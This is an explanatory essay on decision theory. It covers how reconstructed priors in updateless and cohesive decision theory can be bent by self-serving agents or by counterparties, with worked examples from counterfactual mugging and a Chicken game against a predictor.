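# How reconstructed priors can be manipulated by agents and their counterparties

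## What is a reconstructed prior, and why would an agent act on one?

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it takes a given body of evidence into account. A reconstructed prior is one the agent works out after seeing the evidence, to represent what it believed earlier or should have believed. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent (such as a person, firm or computer program) ought to act under uncertainty. Under some decision theories, an agent should follow the plan that looked best before it learned what it now knows. To judge plans this way, the agent needs a set of earlier beliefs, but often there is no record of them, either because nobody wrote them down or because the agent never formed any about the matter. The agent therefore reconstructs them when it can already see which answer would suit it.

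### Counterfactual mugging

Most of the debate about acting on earlier beliefs uses a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the online *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, a predictor who never errs or lies, flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the $100.

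Ex ante, judged from before the flip, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. (A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might find itself in.) Ex post, judged from after the agent has learned how the coin fell, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing at all.

The two best-known decision theories both recommend keeping the money. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about, and handing over $100 now cannot change a coin that has already landed. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the outcome is likely to be given that one performs them, and once the coin is known to have landed tails, paying only makes the agent $100 poorer. Yet *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, points out that an agent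 following either theory would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. According to LessWrong's overview of the problem, people generally accept that an agent who can commit in advance should do so, and they dispute only what it should do if it didn't.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a more ordinary game that is equivalent to the story of the supernatural stranger demanding cash. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by being accurate, and he understands how Alice thinks. If she draws Low, showing the card costs her nothing, since Bob will set p to zero. But if she is someone who shows Low cards, Bob can infer High whenever she hides one, and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never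 shows her card, Bob can do no better than one half, and she loses 25 cents whatever she draws. To anyone who considers only the card in her hand, hiding a Low card seems to waste 25 cents, but her willingness to hide it is what prevents Bob from inferring when she has a High one.

### Updatelessness, and the agent that comes to it late

An updateless agent pays Omega and hides the card because it follows the policy that is best according to its prior, even after learning which case it is in. Wei Dai first stated this idea in full in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), describing the agent as a computer program. The program receives all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. Its designer has given it a list of possible worlds, a weight for each, and a measure of how good each course of events would be. An ordinary Bayesian program would use the input to rule out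 some worlds and rescale the weights of the rest. Dai's program skips that step and chooses the output that does best over the whole weighted list. Worlds where the output makes no difference don't affect the comparison.

Dai works through counterfactual mugging with an agent that starts with $100. If the agent pays, it ends with nothing after losing the flip and $10,100 after winning it, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. The gap is again $4,950. Paying is the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, as long as a disposition to pay raises the chance of Omega predicting payment by more than one percentage point. Paying costs $50 on average, because the agent has a half chance of losing $100, and each percentage point adds $50 in expected winnings, which is half of 1% of $10,000.

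The problem supplies the one-half in that calculation, but a real agent has to get it from somewhere. Demski (2024) argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory) that this step deserves far more attention than it gets. Omega announces that the coin has landed tails. To apply the theory, whoever is analysing the problem ignores the announcement and constructs a prior that gives heads and tails 50 percent each. So the textbook case already involves a small reconstruction, but nobody comments on it because everyone agrees about fair coins.

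Suppose an agent adopts updatelessness only after it has seen tails. If it uses its present beliefs as its prior, it gives heads a probability of zero, and the policy of paying is worth 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100, a loss of $100. It will be updateless from then on and will still refuse to pay. To reach the $4,950, it has to judge policies from an earlier state of knowledge. This report calls the moment which that state of knowledge represents "time 0". The label comes from *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, which uses it for the standpoint from which an agent decides to go updateless. A late adopter makes that decision today, but its time 0 has to lie in the past.

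An agent's present beliefs are compatible with more than one earlier prior. For example, an agent now certain that a coin landed tails would be just as certain whether it had initially given heads a probability of 1, 50 or 99 percent.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, describes two problems with reconstructing a prior by asking, "What would I believe if I hadn't seen this evidence?" First, the answer seems underdetermined, because there are several ways to imagine the evidence away. Second, removing one piece of knowledge can also change the agent's standards for weighing evidence. In an example Meacham takes from Patrick Maher, an author knows that her work is popular and regards its popularity as a sign of its importance, but she wouldn't regard popularity that way if she didn't know her own work was popular.

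### Cohesive decision theory

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives the most exact account of how to act on earlier beliefs, though it was written as a reply to a defence of standard decision theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had defended the theory against cases in which it leads people to a bad outcome through a series of individually sensible choices. In one case, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking any given piece is a gain whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had taken none. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed this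 result on Eve's inability to bind herself in advance, rather than on the theory. Meacham thought this failed as a defence, because other decision rules avoid the loss without any binding, and he formulated one of them.

He called the rule cohesive decision theory. It requires an agent to perform the act she would have wanted to bind herself to. A comprehensive strategy, in his terms, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. Its value is

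CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w).

Here CS is the strategy, w ranges over the ways the world might be, ic(w : CS) is the agent's initial credence (her degree of belief at the start) in w on the supposition that she follows the strategy, and iu(w) is how much she initially valued w. The supposition can be causal or evidential, so the theory has two versions. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and does what it prescribes for her current problem. In counterfactual mugging, with an initial credence of one half in heads, the paying strategy scores $4,950 more than the refusing one, so the agent hands over the $100 even though she never promised to.

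According to a footnote, the agent can follow the rule just by making a calculation now, without willpower or an earlier commitment. She still uses what she has learned, because a strategy takes her current credences as part of its input and so can prescribe one act if she sees tails and another if she sees heads. She uses her initial credences only to compare whole strategies.

Several people had objected to Meacham that it is unreasonable to act on initial credences when one now has better-informed ones. In the same footnote, he replies that if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, the objection assumes the theory it is supposed to support. He thinks a decision rule is justified by giving the intuitively correct verdicts. His reply to the objection seems right, but the appeal to intuition supports his rule less strongly in counterfactual mugging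 than in Eve's case. Hardly anyone wants Eve thrown out of the Garden, whereas intuitions about giving Omega $100 are divided, not least because payment after the flip comes too late to win anything. Meacham also grants that his rule has odd results. It implies that an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at the local bar ought to go there, because the best plan is to go and not drink, even though she believes she will probably drink once inside.

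What if the agent doesn't know what her initial credences were? Meacham has a second version of the theory for which she needs only her present state of mind:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ).

The agent lists the credence functions she might have started with (the icᵢ) and calculates the strategy's expected value under each, using her present values u. She then averages the results, weighting each candidate by her current credence cr that it was the real one. Suppose she can't remember whether she took Omega's coin to be fair or was sure it would land tails, and she gives each possibility one half. The paying strategy is worth $4,950 under the first candidate and −$100 under the second, for an average of $2,425. A single prior that gave heads 25 percent would yield the same figure. Refusing would come out ahead only if she were more than 98 percent confident that she had been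 sure of tails.

That is fairly robust at these stakes. But the weights are the agent's current credences, which reflect everything she has learned since, including anything that bears on what she used to think. She also draws up the list of candidates today. To be usable without records, the formula has to rely on her present opinion of the past, so anything that can sway that opinion can sway the verdict.

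### Three readings of "earlier prior"

In a footnote, Meacham gives several ways to understand the function ic, the agent's "initial credences", and later writers have added another. Depending on the reading, ic represents what the agent actually believed, what it should have believed, or what it would have believed had it known of more possibilities.

On the historical reading, an agent's prior is the first credences she actually had. The great merit of this reading is that it makes the prior a matter of fact, so a diary or a witness could show that the agent is wrong about it. Meacham is still uncomfortable with it, because privileging a person's first credences over, say, her last seems arbitrary. His later survey adds further difficulties. On some accounts of evidence he discusses, a subject can come into existence already having evidence, so even her first beliefs would not be free of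 it. Early mistakes can also persist. If someone is certain that an event has a chance of one half but gives it a credence of only 25 percent, ordinary updating can carry the error forward indefinitely, and so can a decision rule that uses the original credence.

On the normative reading, the earlier prior is the one the agent ought to have had. Meacham finds this reading more attractive. He suggests taking ic to be the agent's "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, and he mentions a related suggestion from Dennis Whitcomb, the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation. Objective Bayesians hold that everyone has the same ur-priors, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ from person to person. On this reading, the agent's past errors don't affect the prior. But a record of what someone believed can't settle what she should have believed,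 and there may be more than one defensible answer. In his later survey, Meacham looks at rules that replace flawed initial credences with the nearest rational ones, and notes that several corrections may tie for nearest. He also describes people who change their minds, perhaps reasonably, about how to weigh simplicity against unification when comparing theories. Such a change alters what they think they should have believed all along, without any new evidence.

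Demski reaches a similar conclusion through an imagined conversation about building an AI that acts on the human prior. The designers have narrowed that prior down to two candidates and can't tell which is right, though the AI will be able to. One candidate is so wrong that acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic by human standards, so the AI should find out which is correct and stop hedging. Demski holds that people are in the same position, still learning which prior they endorse, and should revise it as they learn. The second version of cohesive decision theory allows this, since the weights on the candidates change with the agent's current opinion. This is a good argument against freezing a bad prior, and it also means that an agent may legitimately change the standard by which it decides while it is making a decision.

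The third reading deals with possibilities the agent had never thought of. Demski and Garrabrant observe that doing what one's earlier self would have committed to makes sense only if that earlier self could foresee every situation, which a realistic agent can't. In Meacham's example, someone is 40 percent confident in one theory and 60 percent confident in another, then hears of a third that is incompatible with both. The first two theories already have all the probability, so ordinary updating will never give the third any. Macé and colleagues propose that the agent use the probabilities it now thinks it should have assigned at time 0 to everything it can now conceive of. They call acting on the result open-minded updatelessness. Strictly, this is the normative reading applied to a longer list of possibilities, but it deserves separate treatment because the agent can be blameless at every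 stage and because someone else may have supplied the new possibility.

Whether an agent should pay can depend on whether it uses the prior it actually held or the one it should have held. Suppose its diary shows that on the morning of the flip it gave heads a probability of 0.5 percent, for no good reason. Under that prior, the policy of paying was worth 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, so the agent should refuse. Under the prior it should have held about an ordinary coin, the policy was worth $4,950, so it should pay. Then the agent hears of Demski's invented Lizard World, where the inhabitants richly reward any visitor whose policy is to act on updated beliefs, and so to refuse Omega. If the agent concludes that it would have given itself an even chance of ending up there instead of on Earth, the policy of paying Omega is worth half of $4,950, and any lizard reward above $4,950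 makes refusal the better policy again.

### Who does the bending

An agent that has lost the flip and wants to keep its $100 has a motive to settle on the diary or the lizards. A flattering prior is a reconstructed prior that an agent chooses because it favours the position the agent turned out to occupy. The agent can carry out this manipulation alone, and may hardly notice doing so because many respectable considerations are available to support its choice. It would avoid this by reconstructing its prior with scrupulous honesty.

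Honesty protects an agent much less against manipulation by a counterparty, another agent who gains or loses by what the first one does. A counterparty who wants the $100 tries to influence the inputs to the reconstruction: which possibilities the agent has heard of, how it divides them up, and what it believes would have happened had the coin landed the other way. The agent can then reconstruct its prior honestly, follow the best policy under that prior, and pay the counterparty who manipulated the result.

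## Can an agent gain by choosing its prior after the fact?

An agent that has lost the coin flip and wants to keep its $100 could tilt its reconstructed prior in several ways. Anyone who reconstructs a prior has to pick a date for time 0, decide which later knowledge to remove, list the possibilities and assign weights to them. Each of these choices has more than one defensible answer, and the agent makes all of them already knowing how the coin landed.

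### What a reconstruction leaves open

Updateless decision theorists disagree about how early time 0 should be. One critic, who spent a week talking with many of them, describes their views in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. The strongest view, perhaps the original one, puts time 0 as early as possible, even before the agent existed, because other agents may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point the agent knows nothing about the universe, except perhaps what pure reason can establish. A milder view puts time 0 at the agent's creation, or a little later, when it has learned some basic facts. The critic thinks the early dates are dangerous because an agent that knew almost nothing at time 0 will keep acting on the mistaken beliefs it had then.

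The agent's prior can differ between two dates even if both come before the flip. Suppose that on Monday the agent hears that someone will flip a coin, and it gives heads 50 percent. On Tuesday it learns that the coin is bent and lands heads only 38 percent of the time. On Wednesday the coin lands tails and Omega appears. Someone could legitimately choose Monday's prior because it is the earliest, or Tuesday's because it is the best informed before the flip.

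The time from which an agent takes its prior can also move. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case in which Omega asks for another $100 every week because of the same coin flip. A strictly updateless agent pays forever, losing $10,000 in the first hundred weeks. Demski considers a rule called Eventual Learning, under which the agent acts on a prior that lags behind its current beliefs but keeps moving forward, so it eventually takes into account that the coin landed tails and stops paying. Demski does not go so far as to endorse this as a true norm. The rule doesn't specify the lag, and even an agent with no lag would satisfy it, so whoever chooses the lag also chooses the week in which the payments end.

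To remove its knowledge of how the coin landed, an agent has to delete more than that one belief. Omega only asks for money after tails, so if the agent deletes "the coin landed tails" but keeps "Omega is asking me for $100", it will infer tails at once and be as certain as before. It also has to delete the request and everything else that depends on the result, but keep the rules of the game, which it needs to work out what either policy is worth. Because the agent learned the rules and the result in the same conversation, it never knew the rules without also knowing the result. It therefore has no memory of the state of knowledge it is trying to recover and can't check its reconstruction that way.

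The critic notes that updateless decision theory, as Wei Dai introduced it, uses the agent's earlier beliefs about logic as well as its earlier beliefs about the world. Demski's essay describes a version of the mugging in which Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that keeps its knowledge of arithmetic can calculate the digit and be sure of it, while one that sets that knowledge aside gives even and odd a probability of one half each. The critic would not build a robot that sets its arithmetic aside, since it might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about maths.

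When an agent reconstructs a prior by forgetting some of what it knows, it is choosing a more ignorant agent to follow. Forgetting everything is no use, because an agent that knows nothing can't compute a plan or even write one down. The agent therefore has to decide where to stop forgetting, and each stopping point gives it a different imaginary adviser. It can choose an adviser for what the adviser knows and how well the adviser reasons, and then follow the advice whatever it is, or it can read all the advice first and choose the adviser it agrees with. An onlooker who sees only the final choice can't tell which it did.

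Demski and Garrabrant point out that an ideal Bayesian's prior already contains every possibility. Any other agent has to list the possibilities and then assign them probabilities. Macé and colleagues deliberately don't specify how to assign these probabilities. Their model takes a theory of how to set priors as an input, and they expect an agent's principles for setting priors to change as it reflects. Their examples show that reasonable principles can lead to very different priors. The principle of indifference gives two hypotheses about an opponent's character a probability of one half each, but considering the kinds of evolutionary process that would have shaped such an opponent could give almost any other split.

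Demski describes a proposal from Scott Garrabrant and a writer known as Diffractor in which the hypotheses inside a prior bargain with one another to set their weights. The prior might then give a fair coin odds other than 50–50. The bargaining fails in a plain counterfactual mugging, because the branch that gains from the payment has nothing to offer the branch that makes it. But a larger bargain could justify paying Omega only some of the time, and Demski sketches a toy analysis of this. If the size of the stakes can legitimately affect the weights, it is harder to object to an agent merely because its prior seems to depend on how much it would have to pay.

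### How far the prior has to move

Whether any of this is worth money to the agent depends on how close the decision was. Let G be the prize Omega would have paid, c the payment it asks for, and p the ex ante chance of the winning side. Paying is the better policy when

pG − (1 − p)c > 0,

which rearranges to

p > c/(G + c).

At the standard stakes, the break-even point is 100/10,100, or about 1 percent, so an agent that wants to refuse has to persuade itself that an ordinary coin had less than a 1 percent chance of landing heads. If the prize is cut to $150, the break-even point rises to 100/250, or 40 percent.

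| Prize, for a payment of $100 | Break-even chance of winning | Ex ante value of paying, fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.0% | $4,950 |
| $1,000 | 9.1% | $450 |
| $150 | 40.0% | $25 |
| $101 | 49.8% | $0.50 |

With a $150 prize, the agent with the bent coin can avoid paying by choosing which day's prior to use. The policy of paying is worth $25 on Monday's prior, but 0.38 × $150 − 0.62 × $100 = −$5 on Tuesday's. At the standard stakes, the agent should do the same thing on either prior.

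Several small shifts in the prior can also change the agent's decision when no single one would. Suppose the prize is $150 again, the coin is ordinary, and the agent reconstructs its prior for heads as 45 percent rather than 50. It should still pay. Suppose instead that it keeps the prior for heads at 50 percent but decides that at time 0 it would have expected Omega to be right only nine times in ten. After heads, a payer then collects the prize 90 percent of the time and a refuser 10 percent of the time, so being a payer adds 80 percentage points, and the agent should still pay. With both shifts, being a payer adds 0.45 × 0.8 × $150 = $54 on average and costs 0.55 × $100 = $55. The expected cost is now one dollar more than the expected gain, so the agent keeps its money. To object, a critic would have to find fault with a five-point adjustment to the coin or a ten-point adjustment to Omega's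 accuracy.

Meacham's formula for an agent that can't remember its initial credences is just as sensitive. With a $150 prize, the policy of paying scores $25 if the agent initially thought the coin was fair and −$100 if it was sure of tails. Refusing therefore scores higher once the agent is more than 20 percent confident that it was initially sure of tails. At the standard stakes, that threshold is 98 percent.

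Small distortions of the prior can only defeat deals that were barely worth making. The ex ante value of paying can also be written as (G + c)(p − p\*), where p\* is the break-even chance. So if moving p by ten percentage points reverses the decision, the policy the agent gives up was worth at most a tenth of G + c by the honest prior, or $25 in the $150 case. Such losses matter more if the payment is $100 million and the prize $150 million, or if the agent meets marginal deals every day and backs out of each one.

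### Two priors and one pot of money

The mugging is an all-or-nothing choice, so distorting the prior doesn't help the agent unless it moves the prior past the break-even point. Many real disputes are over an amount, so even a small distortion affects the outcome.

Suppose A holds 90 and B holds 10, and luck decided which of them would be the rich one. They agree that each should end up with its expected share from before the outcome was known. This is sensible if both dislike risk, since they would have sold each other the same insurance beforehand at a fair price. If A had a 90 percent chance of being the rich one, its expected share was 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82, so it hands over 8. If the chance was 50 percent, its expected share was 50, so it hands over 40.

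Suppose each side reconstructs the prior for itself. A says it had a 90% chance of being the rich one and claims 82, while B says A's chance was only 50% and claims 50. Together they claim 132 out of 100, though neither has rejected the principle they agreed on. In general, A's share is 10 + 80p, where p is A's chance of having been the rich one. Each percentage point A adds to p therefore raises its claim by 0.8, and ten points of disagreement produce 8 units of excess claims.

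A is lucky and the agent facing Omega is not, but both are being asked to pay, so both would prefer a prior that makes their present position likely. Under such a prior, there was little chance of any other outcome to insure against. The party asking for money would prefer a prior that makes the payer's position unlikely.

A and B could average their two priors. With equal weights, A's chance of turning out rich was 70 percent, and A keeps 66. But A did turn out rich, which had a probability of 90 percent on A's account of the odds and 50 percent on B's. If the two accounts were equally credible at the start, a Bayesian would now give A's account a probability of 9/14, or about 64 percent. The averaged chance then rises to nearly 76 percent, and A keeps about 70.6. Even if both parties do this calculation honestly and agree on the answer, it moves the division in favour of whoever was lucky.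 B could fairly complain that they had agreed to set the outcome aside and then used it to pick the prior. A might answer that they were trying to learn what the odds had really been, and that the outcome is evidence about that. A is treating p as a fact to discover, while B is treating it as a term of the agreement, and the principle of ex ante shares doesn't specify which it is.

Martín Soto, replying to comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, points out that updateless agents with different priors may adopt very different policies and so fail to coordinate, much as people do when they insist on different notions of fairness. Soto had seen no convincing argument that even superintelligent agents would mostly converge on beliefs that let them avoid this. An agent that can choose its prior late has an extra reason to diverge, because by then it knows which prior would benefit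 it.

### Does flattery pay?

In the Omega case, an agent that chooses its prior after seeing the coin is following a policy, roughly "after tails, find a prior on which heads was very unlikely, then refuse to pay". Omega predicts that the agent will refuse after tails, whatever its reasoning, and so would have given it nothing after heads. Under the even-odds prior, this policy is worth zero, compared with $4,950 for honest reconstruction.

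Omega's infallibility matters a great deal, because a fallible predictor may reward a flatterer, who never pays. If the predictor always recognises an honest payer but sometimes mistakes a flatterer for one, then with a fair coin the flatterer does better than the honest payer whenever the chance of fooling the predictor is above 1 − c/G. That threshold is 99 percent at the standard stakes, which is too high to count on, but only one third with a $150 prize. With that smaller prize and a predictor who sees through flattery half the time, the flatterer averages $37.50 ex ante and the honest payer $25. So prediction deters flattery well when the agent would need an extreme prior to justify refusing to pay, but poorly when a slight adjustment would be enough.

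Using the $4,950 to argue the agent out of choosing its prior after the fact is also circular, because that figure assumes heads had a chance of one half. An agent that has already settled on 0.5 percent for heads will calculate that the policy of paying was worth −$49.50, and conclude that it lost nothing when Omega predicted it wouldn't pay. Updatelessness can't correct this by itself, because it takes the prior as an input. The agent can see that choosing priors to suit the occasion is a bad policy only if it evaluates that policy with a prior it didn't choose in that way.

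Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the main developers of this family of decision theories, says in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that learning, to an updateless agent, is just reacting to new information the way its past self would want. No past self with an even chance of $10,000 would want its successor to rewrite the odds after losing. This seems right for an agent that was always updateless, or at least had a view about the coin. But an agent that became updateless later may never have thought about Omega, so it would have to reconstruct its prior to work out what its past self "would have wanted".

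### Insurance sold too late

All of this assumes that the agent had some reason to go back to an earlier prior. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, argues that often it has none. Armstrong accepts that an agent should become the kind that pays counterfactual muggers, and should do so early, because that is profitable. But an agent might first hear of the mugging when Omega announces tails. Philosophers may have arguments from symmetry or rationality for handing over the $100 at that point, but there is no argument from profit, because the coin has already landed and the agent can no longer gain from the possibility of heads.

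Armstrong compares the case to arithmetic, replacing "the coin landed tails" with "17 × 19 = 323". Most people are briefly unsure whether this is true (it is). An agent could commit itself to a deal that looks fair while it is unsure, but plainly it should work out the product instead. Armstrong says the same of facts one can check with a little thought, such as questions about one's favourite books.

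The argument is strongest against the earliest possible time 0. Suppose Omega says there was an even chance that you would have been born as someone else, with values you find stupid, and that you therefore owe those values some consideration. An agent can't commit to this deal before it exists, and from the first moment of its existence it has already won. "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late," Armstrong writes. A is in much the same position with its 90, because B is offering it insurance against a loss that everyone can see didn't happen.

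The first of several exceptions Armstrong lists leads to the same break-even formula. To predict the agent, Omega may have simulated it. An agent facing Omega can't rule out that it *is* the simulation, running in a world where the coin landed heads, in which case agreeing to pay earns the real agent $10,000. Let s be the probability it gives to this, and assume it cares about the real agent's money. Paying is then worth sG − (1 − s)c, so the agent should pay if s is above c/(G + c). This threshold is about 1 percent at the standard stakes and 40 percent with a $150 prize. The agent doesn't need to reconstruct a prior because s is a belief it holds now, but it faces the same temptation to adjust the number in its own favor.

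Paying can also be profitable if a large network of agents has agreed to honour such deals and punishes anyone who doesn't. And if other possible worlds are real and the agent cares about what happens in them, it may want to trade with their inhabitants, as it might with anyone else it can't reach. Armstrong doesn't regard either case as a reply to the argument, since each restores the profit motive by changing the situation, and that seems fair.

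Expected future cases matter more, because nearly every agent has some. If future predictors will judge the agent partly by what it does today, paying Omega now can earn it money later. Suppose the agent expects n more offers at the standard stakes, and that paying now raises its chance of being treated as a payer in each of them by q. Paying $100 then brings an expected n × q × $4,950, so it is worthwhile if nq is above about 0.02, which takes only a 2 percentage point increase on a single later offer. With $150 prizes, each later offer is worth only $25, and nq has to be above 4. An agent that expects fewer than five such offers therefore shouldn't pay today, even if paying would guarantee that it is treated as a payer in all of them.

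This gives the agent a good reason to pay, but only on coins that nobody has flipped yet. It can become updateless from today, with today's beliefs as its prior, and collect on all of them. In a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (EDT is evidential decision theory), Wei Dai raises a similar choice about selfish values but reaches no conclusion. An agent could freeze those values, which might mean becoming updateless with its current prior, or rewind them to an earlier state. An agent that wants future profit has a reason to freeze. It has a reason to rewind only if predictors can't or won't distinguish an agent that refuses to pay on old coins from one that will refuse to pay on new ones.

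One can still object that Armstrong assumes the answer by measuring profit ex post, since an agent that has been updateless from the start also counts the heads branch and so finds paying Omega profitable. But the argument concerns an agent that is deciding whether to become updateless, and I don't see why a calculation it doesn't yet accept should persuade it. If the coin was tossed long ago, and nobody is simulating the agent or will hear of its choice, then Armstrong's agent refuses openly and needs no flattering prior. An agent that constructs one usually wants more than the $100, such as to keep being treated as a payer or to keep thinking of itself as one. Anything it can gain beyond what a plain refusal would get it comes from other people continuing to trust it.

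### Honest revision and self-serving choice

An agent can have good reasons to revise its prior after the fact, and the revision may happen to save it money. Accuracy can't distinguish that agent from one that revises its prior in order to save money. Once the coin has landed tails, the most accurate probability for heads is zero, so an agent that went by accuracy alone would always refuse to pay. Demski notes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that whoever applies updateless decision theory to the mugging assumes that the prior describes the situation correctly, for example that the coin is fair. A thoroughgoing subjectivist about probability would reply that no coin is fair in itself, because it lands one way or the other and the 50–50 probability only describes the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know which. Anyone who still uses one half when dealing with Omega is judging the prior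 by a standard other than accuracy. Demski concludes that merely asking which prior to use creates a need for a normative standard for probabilities beyond accuracy.

For this reason Demski prefers to talk about finding "the correct" prior rather than "our" prior. He compares this to a moderate kind of moral realism, on which right and wrong depend on human minds but people can still be mistaken about them. If that is correct, an agent that chooses a prior to suit itself is making a mistake, like someone who keeps a lost wallet and calls it finder's luck. This doesn't settle which prior is correct. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* thinks philosophy as a whole has to work out what our priors contain, which is plausible but doesn't help an agent that has to answer Omega now.

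Even without a full standard, one can ask what prompted the revision. Another commenter, who helped formulate open-minded updatelessness, says the original idea allowed two grounds for revising a prior: the agent becomes aware of new possibilities, or it reflects on its principles for setting priors. Losing the flip is not one of these grounds, but it can easily prompt the agent to reflect. The agent may then find a sound principle that it would never have looked for if it had won, and experiments on self-serving judgement give little reason to expect it to notice that the loss prompted its search.

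The blogger dynomight, in *Good if make prior after data instead of before*, gives the best case for letting the evidence prompt the revision anyway. Suppose you think it equally likely that aliens are visiting Earth and that they aren't. You then consider the pilots' reports and grainy videos. They are hard to explain without aliens, and the lack of a single clear picture is hard to explain with them, so you call it a draw and remain at 50 percent, which dynomight finds absurd. The trouble is that the categories are too coarse. Split them further:

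- no aliens, and people who don't imagine evidence: 41 percent
- no aliens, and people who do: 9 percent
- aliens who leave obvious traces: 49 percent
- aliens who only ever allow blurry footage: 1 percent

Aliens still have a total prior probability of 50 percent. But the evidence now rules out the first and third possibilities and leaves the other two at nine to one against aliens, so the probability of aliens falls to 10 percent. Nobody would have thought of these categories without seeing the evidence. Dynomight therefore recommends looking at the data to find out which distinctions matter, then asking how likely each possibility would have seemed beforehand.

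Dynomight's reconstructed prior is sensible. A commenter objects that a prior which depends on the data is no longer properly Bayesian and loses the usual guarantees, including protection against sets of bets that are certain to lose money. It also risks counting the data twice, once to choose the model and again to support it, though dynomight denied recommending that. The commenter's simplest remedy is to build the categories on part of the data and keep the rest for the test. The agent facing Omega can't do this, because it has only one coin, which has already landed. It also has $100 at stake in its choice of categories, whereas dynomight loses nothing if the answer turns out to be 50 percent.

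A rougher check is to imagine that the agent's bent coin had landed the other way. Suppose it had landed heads, and the agent could collect the $150 prize only by showing that it would have paid after tails. If the agent would then have argued for Monday's odds instead of Tuesday's 38 percent, it is choosing the date by the result. A and B can try the same check by swapping places and seeing whether each still defends its own odds. This catches crude cases, but it works less well on an agent that applies its principles consistently after looking only for principles that favor one side. An agent that is bad at imagining itself in the other position may also pass sincerely.

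Demski's critics also doubt that even honest revision can be made safe. One of them, commenting on the same essay, argues that which beliefs an agent endorses is a fact about the world like any other, so the agent has no reason to assume that nobody will punish it for updating on that fact. In the general case, the critic says, an agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe. Demski is content to assume the problem away to get clean results, provided that the resulting theory also handles it tolerably well, and suggests paying Omega on some occasions and not on others, to get some of the benefit of updatelessness without sacrificing too much in any one branch. The critic replies that this only spreads the choice over many cases, because in each one the agent still either lets what it has learned affect its decision or doesn't.

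## How can a counterparty exploit an agent by making it aware of new possibilities?

An open-minded updateless agent revises its prior whenever it conceives of something new, so a counterparty can profit by choosing which possibilities to reveal to it. Macé and colleagues show how this works in a small game but still defend open-minded updatelessness.

### Chicken against a predictor

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. In this version, one driver is a predictor who foresees the other's policy perfectly and does whatever is best against it. The other driver, Alice, sees the predictor's move before she makes her own. She gets 0, her best outcome, if she dares after the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash.

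If Alice acts on her updated beliefs, she will swerve once the predictor has dared, because swerving gives her −1 and crashing gives her −10. The predictor foresees this and dares, so she gets −1. But if her policy is to dare whatever she sees, the predictor foresees that daring would lead to a crash, so it swerves and she gets 0 without crashing. An updateless Alice compares the two policies from the start of the game (time 0) and chooses to dare.

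This works only against predictors that respond to Alice's policy. Macé and colleagues call these "normal" and add a "crazy" type, which dares whatever her policy is. They define this type to include predictors that dare by mistake or because they wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve. They also suggest that evolution might have given some agents a preference for crashing. Their more realistic example comes from bargaining, where the other side may have committed to a demand because of a principle of fairness that Alice has never thought of.

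Suppose for now that Alice knows about both types, and let p(C) be her prior probability that the predictor is crazy. If she always dares, a normal predictor swerves and a crazy one crashes into her, so the policy is worth

U(always dare) = 0 × (1 − p(C)) − 10 × p(C) = −10p(C).

If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, both types dare, and she gets

U(swerve when dared) = −1.

She should therefore swerve if p(C) is above 1/10. In general, the threshold is the loss from giving way divided by the loss from a crash, so if the loss from a crash were 100, she should swerve if p(C) is above 1/100.

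Below the threshold, the policy requires Alice to dare even when she knows she will crash. A normal predictor never dares against a driver who always dares, so if she sees the predictor dare, she can be sure that it is crazy. She dares anyway, just as she pays Omega after tails.

### How the normal predictor exploits her

Now suppose that Alice starts out aware only of the normal type. She hasn't judged crazy predictors to be unlikely; the idea has never crossed her mind. She plans to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve. Then it dares. Nothing on her list of possibilities can explain this, and Macé and colleagues assume that the crazy type now occurs to her. (They note that she might instead wonder whether the predictor had really swerved and her senses had deceived her.)

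If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores the new possibility and dares as planned. If she is open-minded, she estimates the probability she should have given the crazy type at time 0, had she thought of it, and uses it to judge her policies. Unlike in ordinary updating, she doesn't treat the dare as evidence about which type she faces, and if the reconstructed p(C) is 5 percent, she still dares. A driver who updated on the dare would give way every time, however rare crazy predictors were.

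If the reconstructed p(C) comes out above 1/10, she swerves, and the normal predictor can use this against her. It foresees what she will do in each of three situations:

- she sees it swerve
- she sees it dare and the crazy type doesn't occur to her
- she sees it dare and the crazy type does occur to her

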